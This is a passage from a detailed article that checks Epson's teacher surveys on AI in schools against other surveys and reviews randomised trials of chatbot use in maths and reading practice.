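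For the claim about skills, which is plausible, Epson cites a University of East London page on preparing graduates for future jobs. The claim that immersive learning produces critical thinking is poorly supported. Its source is EdTech's *How Immersive Technology Champions the Four C's of Learning*, a magazine feature from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The feature doesn't mention projectors and consists mostly of examples from American schools. Students with disabilities in Massachusetts toured their town centre through headsets before walking there, and middle school students in Pennsylvania went on a scavenger hunt in a virtual forest. These sound like good lessons, but the feature contains no test results and no comparison with students who did the same work without headsets, so it can't show that anyone's critical thinking improved.

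The last footnote, on projectors, cites *Modern Projectors Offer Immersive Learning Opportunities Across Campus* (2025), also in EdTech. This is an interview with Ramzi Shakra, a senior product manager at Epson America, so Epson is in effect citing itself for the claim that matters most to its sales. Shakra talks about universities, where projectors can cover the sides of buildings with images at the start of term or light up a sports floor before a game, and explains how to install them in batches. The page ends with a "Brought to you by" line, which usually marks sponsored content, and Epson's blog republished the interview in April 2025.

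Marteklas still repeats the recommendation in her Polish article for CHIP Polska. She suggests immersive lessons with virtual reality and "modern interactive projectors", links to the same 2020 feature, and says this could be a much better solution. Readers therefore get the idea partly as a journalist's advice, although she attributes the case for projection to Epson.

In January, Henkelmann-Hillebrand had gone further and called immersive learning "proven to help teach these uniquely human skills", according to Education Business. Researchers are more cautious. *Not All Immersive Technologies Are Equal* (2026), a study in the journal *Education Sciences*, compares virtual reality on an ordinary computer screen, virtual reality in a headset, and immersive rooms, which typically surround a class with images projected on the walls. Across 21 schools, the team interviewed 31 teachers, observed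 lessons and gave questionnaires to 252 students.

Immersive rooms had the weakest outcomes. Students reported learning more with the desktop version, the least immersive of the three, while headsets gave a stronger sense of being there but somewhat less control. The room is the format closest to what Epson sells, so these results count against the company's advice, but only weakly. The researchers measured how much students felt they had learned, which can differ from how they would score on a test, and 252 students divided among three technologies and 21 schools is a small number for ranking products.

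Other accounts disagree about whether more immersion helps. eSchool News' *Reaching the 4Cs with 3D and virtual reality* (2022), by a teacher, cites a 2020 research review which concluded that virtual reality has less effect on learning when students use ordinary laptops instead of immersive equipment. That is the reverse of the order in the 2026 study. The same teacher had waited eagerly for headsets, but some students were already bored with them because they had one at home. In *Immersive learning* (2025), written for Pearson, an education company that sells its own products, Hopman-Droste takes a middle position. She writes that immersive experiences can improve learning, but that a more immersive lesson is not automatically more effective, and that the design of the lesson matters too.

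Part of the confusion comes from the term "immersive learning", which covers a headset that shuts out the room, a phone that adds a skeleton to the picture of a desk, and a large image on a wall. A good result for one is weak evidence for the others. Sellers distinguish between them when it helps their case. Misco's *Beyond the Front Row*, a page promoting Epson projectors, calls headsets potentially "costly and isolating" and recommends projection instead. But the feature that Epson cites as evidence for immersive learning is largely about headsets.

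Even good evidence that immersive lessons teach biology wouldn't show that they solve the problem teachers complained about, which is that students use AI to avoid thinking. A student who explores a projected rainforest in class can still have a chatbot write the report on it. To support its advice, Epson would need something like a trial in which some classes explore the projected rainforest, others discuss the same material from a book, and all of them later write about it under supervision. None of the sources in its release describes such a trial.

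A school considering a projector should therefore judge it as a projector, by whether students at the back can read the text and whether teachers will use it often enough to justify the price. The 80% figure doesn't help answer either question. In the September survey, the teachers asked for training.

### Did the share rise from 58% to 68%?

In spring, 58% of teachers in Epson's survey saw a negative effect on learning, and in September 68% did. The descriptions of the two results match almost word for word, so the question was probably the same. Epson has not claimed a rise in its September release, but a journalist or a governor who finds both figures could easily claim a dramatic one.

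IFA Magazine and TechRound give no sample size, fieldwork dates or list of countries for the 58%. The figure most likely comes from the survey Focaldata ran in September 2025. According to Installation International, that survey covered more than 1,600 primary and secondary teachers in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the UK. The Installation International article doesn't mention AI, but Epson's Polish report, *Powrót do podstaw*, does. It covers a Focaldata survey from the same month with the same number of countries. In both this report and the spring release, 78% of teachers agree that AI has an important role if used with care. Epson has not confirmed that the 58% comes from the September survey, but the calculations below assume it does.

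Chance is easy to rule out. With 1,600 teachers in the first survey and 1,227 in the second, the typical random error in the difference between the two percentages, known as the standard error, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,600 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 1,227) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The ten-point gap is about 5.5 times its standard error. Statisticians call this ratio *z*, and a value above 2 is usually enough to reject chance as the explanation. The conclusion doesn't depend much on having found the right earlier survey, because *z* would fall to 2 only if that survey's sample had been as small as about 100 teachers. The formula assumes random samples, which these were not.

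But a difference too large for chance can still come from asking different people, even if no teacher has changed their mind. The 2025 survey included primary teachers, who probably see less of the AI use in question. A 2026 survey by the National Education Union in England found a gap of 38 percentage points between secondary and primary teachers on a question about AI. If the gap on Epson's question were the same, secondary teachers' share of the sample would have to rise by about 26 points (10 ÷ 0.38), for example from 60% to 86%, to add ten points to the result.

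A shift that large is quite possible. In its news list, Epson describes a later release, on students' attention, as a "study of secondary school teachers across six European countries", and Educate to Empower 2026 also covered six countries. If those are the same teachers, the 2026 sample had no primary teachers, and the effect depends on how many the earlier sample had.

| Secondary share in 2025, if 2026 was all secondary | Rise due to the changed mix | Remaining change in opinion |
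|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 points | Up 6 points |
| 74% | 10 points | None |
| 50% | 19 points | Down 9 points |

If the last line were right, teachers would have become less critical of AI even though the published figure rose. That is probably too extreme, because the 38-point gap comes from one country and a different question. With a gap of 15 points, moving from a half-secondary to an all-secondary sample would account for 7.5 of the ten points. The remaining 2.5 would be within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 3.6 points.

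The change of countries matters less. The 2026 survey left out Portugal and the Netherlands. In the Polish report, 69% of Dutch teachers agreed with the similar statement, compared with 60% across all eight countries. If the national samples were equal in size, dropping the Netherlands would lower the average. Even if only 40% of Portuguese teachers had agreed, dropping both countries would raise the average only to about 62%.

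The effects of two other differences between the surveys are harder to quantify. The 2026 sample excluded teachers with IT responsibility, and Epson has not said whether the earlier one did. If those teachers like AI more than others do, excluding them would raise the figure. Teachers also answered the first survey at the start of a school year and the second in July and August, when many had just finished marking a year's work. Their opinions may also have changed, since the software improved and students had another year to get used to it.

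The spring release has a British figure, 60%, but the September one has none. Epson could remove most of the problem with the changed sample, without a new survey, by publishing the 2026 result for British secondary teachers next to the 2025 result for the same group. Until it does, a school should not tell parents that concern rose by ten points in a year.

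## Comparing the result with other surveys of teachers and students

Epson's two surveys were hard to compare because they probably questioned different mixes of teachers. Surveys by different organisations can differ in more ways, and their results can be far apart even on simple facts. The trade union UGT found that 88.6% of teachers in the Spanish region of Castile and León used AI in their teaching at least occasionally. *TALIS 2024 Results* (2024), which reports a survey of teachers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a figure of 35% for Spain.

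Both results could be right. UGT covered one region and the OECD the whole country. Teachers interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a union's questions about it. The OECD collected its answers in early 2024, and teachers have taken up AI quickly since then.

It is best to compare the percentages only after checking whether the two surveys asked the same question, put it to the same kind of people, ran at about the same time and recruited in a similar way. If all four match, a similar result supports Epson's finding and a different one casts doubt on it. If they don't all match, even identical percentages may be a coincidence.

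The table below compares Epson's two main results with those of the four surveys that asked the closest questions. The OECD's *Teaching for today’s world* reports the results on AI from its Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). The National Education Union's *State of education* covers the teachers' union's members in England. Quarry's *‘Get AI out of schools’* reports a survey of teachers and school leaders in New South Wales, Australia, by the consultancy Learning First. The students' results come from a survey for Oxford University Press, which Johnston (2026) describes in *AI in schools risks 'dumbing down a generation', report warns*.

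| Sponsor | Statement or question | Who answered | When | Recruitment | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epson | Worry that AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage | 1,227 teachers in six European countries | July and August 2026 | Online panel | 80% |
| Epson | Students' use of AI to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning | The same teachers | July and August 2026 | Online panel | 68% |
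| OECD | AI lets students present other people's work as their own | Lower secondary teachers, average for 27 OECD members | 2024 | Random samples of schools and teachers | 72% |
| National Education Union | Pupils' critical thinking has declined because of AI | 9,408 teachers in English state schools | February 2026 | Union members | 66% in secondary schools, 28% in primary |
| Learning First | Worry about AI's future impact on education | New South Wales educators whose students use AI for schoolwork | Undated | Not given by Quarry | 80% |
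| Oxford University Press | AI has had a negative impact on my skills and development at school | 2,000 pupils aged 13 to 18 | Reported in March 2026 | Not given by Johnston | 62% |

Apart from the English primary teachers, every row has a result between 62% and 80%. But each row is based on a different question, and only Epson asked about pace.

### The best samples

TALIS has by far the best sample of these surveys. In 2024, it covered 280,000 educators in 55 education systems, according to the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*. The organisers draw schools at random and then teachers within them, rather than recruiting teachers from a panel. In Spain, 9,098 secondary teachers in 507 schools filled in a questionnaire that took 45 to 60 minutes, according to Sanz (2025) in *Informe TALIS de la OCDE*. The response rate among teachers was 94%.

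That response rate limits the error caused by differences between teachers who answer surveys and those who don't, which nobody can estimate for Epson's survey. Even if the missing 6% of Spanish teachers were 30 percentage points less worried than those who answered, including them would lower the result by less than two points.

The TALIS result closest to Epson's is about cheating. The Spanish Ministry of Education's *TALIS 2024. Informe español* reports that 72% of teachers across the OECD, and 76% in Spain, agreed that AI lets students present other people's work as their own. Across the OECD, 66% agreed that AI gives inappropriate or incorrect recommendations, 44% that it puts students' data at risk, 42% that it amplifies biases and 25% that it suggests unsuitable teaching methods.

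Nearly three times as many teachers agreed with the statement about copying as with the one about teaching methods, which suggests that they weren't simply agreeing with everything. Epson has published only high percentages for teachers, so readers can't check its results in the same way.

The 72% is weaker evidence of a worry about AI in particular, because around seven in ten teachers also agreed in the OECD's survey that digital tools in general lead students to hand in material from the internet as their own. Teachers suspected students of copying homework before ChatGPT existed, and in early 2024 they thought AI was about as likely to encourage it as the rest of the internet.

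TALIS also shows how widely the countries in Epson's six-country average may differ. Among the countries both surveys covered, the share of lower secondary teachers who had used AI in the previous year ranged from 14% in France to 45% in Poland, and the EU average was 32% (Euronews, 2025). Spain's share was 35%, and the OECD found 25% in Italy. The OECD's definition of AI includes speech recognition and software that analyses students' data, so the figures for chatbots alone were probably lower.

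The OECD warns against reading too much into differences between countries, because teachers' reports about themselves depend partly on culture. A gap of a few points can be ignored for that reason, but Poland's figure is three times that of France. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, written for a global federation of teachers' unions, also reports that only 9% of French teachers had covered AI in professional learning in the past year, compared with 38% across the OECD. French and Polish teachers who tell Epson that AI is arriving too fast may be describing very different classrooms.

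These figures are more than two years old, but more recent evidence on use is available for Germany. News4teachers' *Schulbarometer* (2026) reports the June results of the German School Barometer, a regular survey for the Robert Bosch Foundation. Many German teachers now use AI in their everyday work, but mainly for themselves and not yet in lessons.

A survey of about 3,300 teachers at Bavarian grammar schools, published in September by their professional association, is consistent with these findings. According to bildungsklick's *Bayern*, 80% of the teachers use AI for work. The most common use is creating tasks for students (62%), while just under 40% use AI with students in class. Grammar schools take the more academic students, so the figures may not hold for other German schools. The figures also measure use, so a school can't infer from them how many German teachers are worried.

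*La IA al otro lado de los pupitres* (González, 2026), a report for the broadcaster RTVE, describes teachers in Spain who are eager to use AI but worried about its effect on students' cognitive abilities. González wrote it a week after PISA results showed that Spain's reading score had fallen 23 points since 2022. The report fits the survey evidence, but a journalist's impression can't establish how common the worry is.

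### Secondary and primary teachers in England

The National Education Union's survey comes closest to Epson's 68%, with 66% of its secondary teachers agreeing that pupils' critical thinking had declined because of AI. The Sun Daily's *UK teachers warn AI harms student critical thinking* (2026) dates the survey to February, about five months before Epson's fieldwork.

The questions overlap but aren't the same. Critical thinking is only one part of learning, and a languages teacher might think that AI weakens students' arguments but improves their vocabulary. The union's statement is also stronger, because agreeing with it means believing that a decline has already happened and that AI caused it. A teacher who thinks that copying from a chatbot is bad for learning, but hasn't seen their class get worse, could agree with Epson's statement and disagree with the union's.

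Only 28% of primary teachers agreed, so the match depends on whom Epson questioned. If *s* is the share of secondary teachers in a sample, the union's figures would give a combined result of

28 + 38 × *s* per cent.

A sample of only secondary teachers would give 66%, one with three quarters secondary teachers about 57%, and one with half 47%. If Epson's 1,227 teachers all work in secondary schools, as one of its later releases suggests, the two surveys agree almost exactly. If a quarter of them teach in primary schools, Epson's teachers were about 11 points more critical than the union's members.

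TALIS confirms that primary teachers worry less than lower secondary teachers, and not only in England. The Spanish Ministry of Education found gaps of more than ten points on most of the risks in six of the ten countries with comparable data for both levels. In Spain, the gaps on copying, bias and bad recommendations were between 10 and 19 points. In five of eight education systems, upper secondary teachers were more likely than lower secondary teachers to say that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own.

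A gap of 10 to 19 points is much smaller than the 38-point gap in England, though the questions differ. If teachers in Epson's survey differ by a similar amount, a change in the mix of teachers surveyed could still explain much of the rise from 58% to 68%.

Younger teachers were also more likely to agree with the union's statement. Morning Star's *Children losing critical thinking skills due to AI, secondary teachers say* reports that 57% of teachers in their twenties agreed, compared with 39% of those aged 50 or over. Younger teachers might be more likely to work in secondary schools, but that would explain the whole 18-point difference only if the share in secondary schools were 47 points higher among the young (18 ÷ 0.38), which is hard to believe. So the concern doesn't seem to come from older staff resisting a new technology. The age gap also makes Epson's unpublished results for 611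 trainees and recent recruits more interesting, since this group could be even more critical than the established teachers.

One in three of the secondary teachers "strongly agreed", about half of all those who agreed. Epson has not published a similar breakdown, so it is unclear how firmly the 68% in its survey hold their view.

The sample of 9,408 is large enough that chance hardly matters, but it consists of union members who chose to reply, so it may not represent all teachers. The union also has a stake in the subject and ran the survey ahead of its annual conference. Teachers who suspect that AI will replace them have a reason to think badly of it. Only 14% of those surveyed supported a government plan to give disadvantaged students AI tutors, and nearly half opposed it.

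Most of these teachers use AI themselves, however. According to the National Education Union, 76% used it for their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Teacher Tapp, which surveys a panel of teachers in England, found something similar. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that most were using AI at least weekly by autumn 2025 and only 12% had never used it.

The sponsors also have different interests, since the union represents teachers and Epson sells projectors. They found their respondents through different channels too. These differences make it less likely that either sponsor's interests or method produced the result. However, both surveys relied on volunteers, which is a weakness.

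### The United States and Australia

Teachers outside Europe report much the same mixture of use and concern. An Ipsos poll of 545 American teachers for NPR found that many were saving time with AI, but a majority worried that it was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves (Gaines, 2026, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*). That concern is close to the English statement on critical thinking. The sample is small, but large enough to show roughly where American teachers stand.

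The 80% of educators who were worried in the New South Wales survey matches Epson's headline figure, but it covers only those whose students use AI for schoolwork, and they were worried about AI's future impact on education, not about whether schools can manage it now. Quarry reports that about half of secondary teachers said their students used AI for schoolwork. If 80% of that half were worried, they make up about 40% of all secondary teachers. The share of all secondary teachers who worry could then be anywhere from about 40%, if none of the others do, to about 90%, if all of them do.

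Learning First also has a firm position. Its chief executive, Ben Jensen, who co-wrote the study, told Quarry that the research on students' use of AI was clear and "it's not good". The study calls for immediate restrictions on that use. The survey is still useful evidence that Australian teachers are concerned, because it had more than 4,000 respondents from government, Catholic and independent schools. It also found that about three quarters of teachers used AI themselves.

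TALIS, which has a better sample, supports the Australian result. More than four in five Australian lower secondary teachers said that AI lets students misrepresent others' work as their own, according to Teacher magazine's *AI in the classroom*. In the Spanish Ministry of Education's comparison, concern was among the highest in Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Turkey, and among the lowest in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden.

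So worry about AI is not unique to Europe, and it is less common in parts of Europe than in other places. Epson's 2026 survey included none of those five less worried countries. A headline about "80% of European teachers" being worried would therefore extend the result to countries where the true figure may well be lower.

### What students report

In the Oxford University Press survey, 80% of pupils said they regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62% said it had negatively affected their skills and development at school. It matters that many students say this themselves, because adults have long complained about what new technology does to the young.

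If 80% of pupils use AI regularly and 62% think it has harmed them in some way, at least 42% must be in both groups, because only 20% aren't regular users.

The harm may be slight. According to Johnston, around one in four pupils agreed that AI makes it too easy to find answers without doing the work. 12% said it limits their creative thinking, and similar numbers said it makes them less likely to solve problems or to write creatively. These answers would add up to only about 60% even if no pupil chose more than one, so the 62% is probably the share who picked at least one item from a longer list. That figure would count a pupil with one minor complaint the same as a pupil who can no longer write a paragraph without help.

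Oxford University Press also has a commercial interest, because it publishes school textbooks that compete with free chatbot answers. But pupils gain nothing by admitting that a tool they use every week is bad for them, so their admission is more credible than a complaint about someone else. It is still their own impression rather than a test result.

The British figure of 80% also helps to check Epson's figures on student use. Epson's results suggest that between 66% and 90% of all its students use AI weekly, with the 70s or low 80s most likely, and the British figure falls within that narrower range. The comparison is inexact because "regularly" may mean less than once a week and the British survey included pupils as young as 13.

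A survey of young people for the British internet safety charity Childnet found that 97% use AI tools, according to the National Education Union's *Surveys show extraordinary scale of young people's use of AI tools*. That figure covers any use of AI tools, including use only for fun, so the ten-point gap between it and Epson's 87% does not show that use for school has grown.

Nearly half of the Oxford pupils worried that classmates were using AI without teachers being able to tell. Epson asked teachers about undeserved grades but published no comparable answer from students, who probably know more about what their classmates do.

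### Teachers who use AI and still think it harms students

Some results look more favourable to AI. The education company Pearson (2026) reports in its *School & College Report* for the UK that the number of teachers seeing a positive impact from AI is "up 142% since 2024". This is a relative rise, and the page announcing it gives no starting figure. An increase of 142% means multiplying by 2.42, so if 10% of teachers saw a positive impact in 2024, 24% do now, and if 30% did then, 73% do now. The starting share can't have been above 41%, or the current share would exceed 100%. On Pearson's figures, then, most British teachers were not reporting a positive impact two years ago, and it is unclear whether most do today. Pearson sells digital learning products, so it has a commercial interest in enthusiasm for AI, just as Epson has one in calls for more paper.

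Epson's earlier survey had a favourable result too, with 78% of teachers agreeing that AI has an important role in education if used carefully. But 58% said that students' use of it for schoolwork harms learning. As with the pupils, the two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 36% of teachers (78 + 58 − 100) must have said both.

Education International reports that in TALIS, 52% of teachers believed that AI helps adapt materials to students' different abilities, and 72% saw a risk of misrepresented work. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% of teachers held both views, and the true share is probably higher.

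That is consistent. A teacher who asks a chatbot for ten practice questions on fractions wants the questions, and it doesn't matter who wrote them as long as they are good. A student who asks the chatbot to answer them gets answers nobody needs and misses the practice, which was the purpose of the exercise.

Teachers' use of AI fits this distinction. In Wespieser's figures, 54% use it to plan lessons and 50% to create quizzes, but only 11% use it while teaching. The German and English surveys also found that teachers use AI mostly for preparation. Teachers who complain about AI but use it themselves are therefore not necessarily being hypocritical.

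The Spanish Ministry of Education compared countries in TALIS and found that where more secondary teachers saw benefits in AI, more also saw risks. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Because this correlation is between countries, it doesn't show that the same teachers saw both. In a country where half the teachers saw only benefits and the other half saw only risks, both figures would still be high. The overlap calculated above is better evidence about individual teachers.

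The correlation might also come from acquiescence, since a country where people readily agree with statements would score high on both benefits and drawbacks. But that habit should also have affected answers about digital tools in general, and for those the ministry found a moderate negative correlation between perceived benefits and drawbacks. The ministry suggests that AI is new and powerful enough to raise hopes and fears together, which seems reasonable.

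### Which of Epson's findings have support

Epson's finding that 68% of teachers see a negative effect on learning has the most support from other surveys. Secondary teachers in England gave a similar answer to a similar question, most American teachers in the Ipsos poll had a related worry, and most British pupils reported some harm to themselves. This support applies only to teachers of older students. The English figure for primary teachers was less than half as high, so a primary school can't assume that two thirds of its staff hold this view. These surveys all measure what people believe, and their agreement doesn't show that the belief is correct.

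Other surveys partly support Epson's finding that 88% of teachers say students see AI as an easy way to avoid critical thinking. They found the same complaint at lower rates, and only about a quarter of the British pupils said that AI makes it too easy to get answers without doing the work. Since Epson asked how students see AI, students' own answers deserve more weight than teachers' answers.

The 72% who believe that students "may" be getting undeserved grades happens to match the OECD average for misrepresented work. The two questions are related, but a teacher can think that AI makes copying possible without thinking that it has changed anyone's grade. None of the other surveys reports a figure comparable to the 81% who have noticed students dismissing spelling or basic maths.

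Other surveys support the finding that teachers want training in AI, although how strong that wish appears depends on how the question is worded. In TALIS, three quarters of the OECD teachers who hadn't used AI said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. The OECD put that share at 79% in France. Far fewer teachers reported a "high level" of need for training in AI: 24% in France, 30% in Spain and, according to the OECD, 28% in Poland. In Italy, AI was not among the three most common training needs, so the share can't have been above 17%. Epson's 78% is the share who want more training, and many of them may want it only mildly. A school with a small training budget could start with the quarter or so of teachers who need it most.

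The headline figure has no direct support from the other surveys, because none of them asked whether AI was entering classrooms faster than schools could manage. The identical 80% from New South Wales comes from a different question put to a narrower group. The finding is plausible, because use among the English union's members rose by 23 points in a single year and few institutions change that fast. But the evidence that teachers worry about students' thinking doesn't show that they worry about pace. A school that wants to quote a figure with independent support should use the 68% and say that it probably describes secondary teachers.

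## Testing the belief that AI use harms learning

The other surveys suggest that many teachers share the view of the 68% in Epson's survey, but a widespread belief can be wrong, and experiments can test it. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign students to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference in test scores probably comes from the AI.

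So far, the results are worst for students who let AI do their work and mixed for those who use it to explain a topic, give hints or comment on a draft.

### Why homework is a poor guide to learning

Performance is how well students do a task with the help they have, while learning is what they can still do later without that help. Before chatbots, good homework was a fair sign of both, because students who handed in correct solutions had usually worked them out themselves.

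Suppose Lena, Tom and Max each hand in ten correctly solved equations. Lena worked alone. Tom got stuck on the fourth, asked a chatbot for a hint and solved the rest himself. Max photographed the page and copied the chatbot's answers. Their teacher can't tell from the answers that Max didn't practise. If she suspects the class of using AI, she may also undervalue Tom's work, even though he practised more than he would have without the hint.

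Teachers' belief that AI use harms learning rests on what they see in lessons and tests as well as in homework. But they rarely know who used AI for what, and they can't see how a student who used a chatbot for a set of equations would have done without it. The student might have solved them alone or copied the answers from a classmate.

Students' homework can improve without a matching improvement in their exam scores, even when the AI is a tutor. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 148 students on a university maths course. Some had an AI tool that commented on their proofs and a chatbot that answered questions, and their homework was significantly better than that of the students without them. But Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, who reviewed the research, report that the tools had no significant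 effect on exam scores.

### How AI can remove practice or add it

The teachers' belief has a plausible mechanism. To solve 3(*x* − 2) = 12, a student must recognise the type of problem and recall a method. Recalling the method makes it easier to recall again, usually more than rereading it would. If she forgets to multiply the 2 by 3, her answer won't fit the equation when she checks it, and she learns what to watch for. After a few dozen equations, she can expand brackets without thinking and give more attention to harder problems.

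If she asks a chatbot for the answer, the software does the recognising, recalling and calculating. She may follow every line of its solution and feel that she understands it, but in the exam she has to produce a solution herself, which is harder.

Handing work to a tool doesn't always reduce learning. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which students who delegate mental work to AI may gain time to explore ideas, or may avoid the effort that would have taught them something. A student who uses a calculator in a physics lesson gets less practice in arithmetic but perhaps more in physics. The effect on learning depends on whether the exercise was meant to teach the delegated part and on what the student does with the time saved.

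AI can also add practice. A student who gets stuck at home with nobody to ask often gives up, and a hint can get her going again. Quick feedback stops her from repeating the same mistake in 20 equations. An explanation in different words may help if she didn't follow the teacher's.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT while practising maths had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The gain was also higher than with help from human tutors, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers chose when the help appeared and what form it took, whereas a student using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the answer.

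### The trial in Turkish high-school maths

The best-known test of what students do with that freedom is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025. The test took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, roughly ages 14 to 17. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details.

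The students had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

Only the practice differed between classes. Some used their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints rather than answers. The school had already placed students in its regular classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to each kind of practice.

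The table gives the average scores out of 100, after adjusting for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that it helped.

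The 17% is a relative fall. The students lost 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from about one point to ten. That loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of a group of 100 down about eight places. The harm is modest, but it resulted from a single practice period for each topic.

GPT Tutor more than doubled the practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. So the trial shows that a chatbot with safeguards can avoid most of the harm, but it doesn't show that one teaches more than a textbook. Both chatbot groups had laptops, so laptops can't explain the difference in their exam scores.

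Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Students' own reports that AI has helped or harmed them are therefore weak evidence.

### Would a newer chatbot do the same harm?

The students may have done badly because the chatbot taught them mistakes. GPT Base ran on GPT-4, which was poor at maths in 2023. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time.

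If GPT-4's mistakes were the main cause, the students should have done worst on exam questions whose practice version it usually got wrong. There was little sign of this for reasoning errors, which made up most of GPT-4's mistakes. The researchers conclude that the students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", taking its answers without working through the material.

The trial's estimates also allow a rough guess about current models, which seldom get school maths wrong. With the error rate set to zero, the estimated loss in the exam falls from 5.4 points to 3.5, so about two thirds of the harm would remain. But the margin of error is about five points either way, so this trial alone can't establish that a chatbot that makes no mistakes does any harm. The same calculation puts the gain in practice at 36 points, compared with the 14 that students actually gained, so homework done with a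 better model would be an even worse guide to learning.

The trial also covered only one subject in one school. The exam came straight after the practice, so it can't show what the students remembered a month later.

### Other trials in schools

More recent trials disagree with each other. The table shows six from Walker and colleagues' review, chosen to include positive, null and negative results.

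| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, grades 7 and 8 | Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of maths lessons for eight weeks, or the usual lessons | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher with AI |
| 58 in US high schools | A textbook adapted by AI, with quizzes and feedback, or a plain digital textbook | Higher scores with AI, both at once and three to seven days later |
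| 90 in Taiwan, grade 10 | Questions and feedback from ChatGPT, feedback from classmates, or neither | Better argumentation and critical thinking with AI |
| 6,997 in the US, grades 6 to 8 | A maths practice program with or without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| 391 in Germany, grades 10 and 11 | Feedback on English essays from GPT-4 or from teachers | No significant difference in revisions or later writing |
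| 344 in England, aged 14 and 15 | Studying two texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both | Lowest comprehension and retention with the chatbot alone |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 up about ten places. But teachers set the objectives, students worked in pairs and the class discussed the results, so the chatbot was only one part of the change. Google also helped run the trial of its own product. Students who were already good at maths gained most, so the tool may widen gaps within a class.

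The largest trial, in 20 American schools, had a less encouraging result, even though its tutor gave hints and explanations. Students with the AI worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, so the help took time away from practice. In some classes, where students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the AI group did better on one of the questions they had practised, but still no better on the broader test. A school that buys an AI tutor should therefore check how many problems students solve themselves, rather than how long they spend in the program.

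In the English trial, students preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, although it led to the worst results. Students who did both did better than those who only used the chatbot. This fits the practice mechanism, since taking notes makes a student select and rephrase the material. The trial used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but that matters less for a task that depends on the student's own effort.

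The German finding of no difference is useful because a teacher with 30 essays to mark can't comment on every draft at once. If AI feedback leads to equally good writing, students could get feedback more often. An earlier German trial with 459 students found that AI feedback led to more revision than no feedback.

The comparison group also matters when a school judges a British trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a study by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 students in five UK secondary schools received help with maths from either an AI tutor or a human one. The AI group did at least as well, and better on new topics. But a human tutor checked the AI's messages before students saw them, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would do unsupervised. The researchers call for studies that give each student one kind of help throughout, follow students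 for several months and use external exams. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in how well AI tutoring works.

Two American studies of Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons, covered about 4,800 sixth-graders in 25 schools. Those who used it scored about eight points higher on one state's reading test and 10.5 points higher on another's. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so schools or teachers who were already improving may have been more eager to adopt it. One study also found no difference on a separate test.

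In Ghana, about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 used a maths chatbot, Rori, for two short sessions a week. Rori gave a hint after a wrong answer and showed the full solution only if the student was still stuck. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* reports a gain of 0.36 standard deviations over their peers in a randomised trial. The students used Rori in study hall, so part of the gain may come from extra time on maths. That extra practice could still be worthwhile for a school where students have no other help.

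Teachers' own use of AI can affect learning too. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye that gave a chatbot to some of 193 teachers for one semester. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they changed very little. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change overall, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been getting below-average results. A trial in England found that ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes of preparation a week without making their lesson plans worse, but it didn't measure students' learning. A teacher who uses AI to prepare lessons isn't doing what Max did, but accepting worksheets without reading them may do similar harm.

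### When students decide how to use AI

In trials, researchers usually tell students which tool to use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is the largest study of what happens when students choose for themselves. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, who work for the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, and their colleagues analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths practice program, covering 3.2 million pieces of student work. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve drawing or moving a graph on screen.

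In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on the word problems fell by 31.3%. It fell by 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders, who are about ten or eleven.

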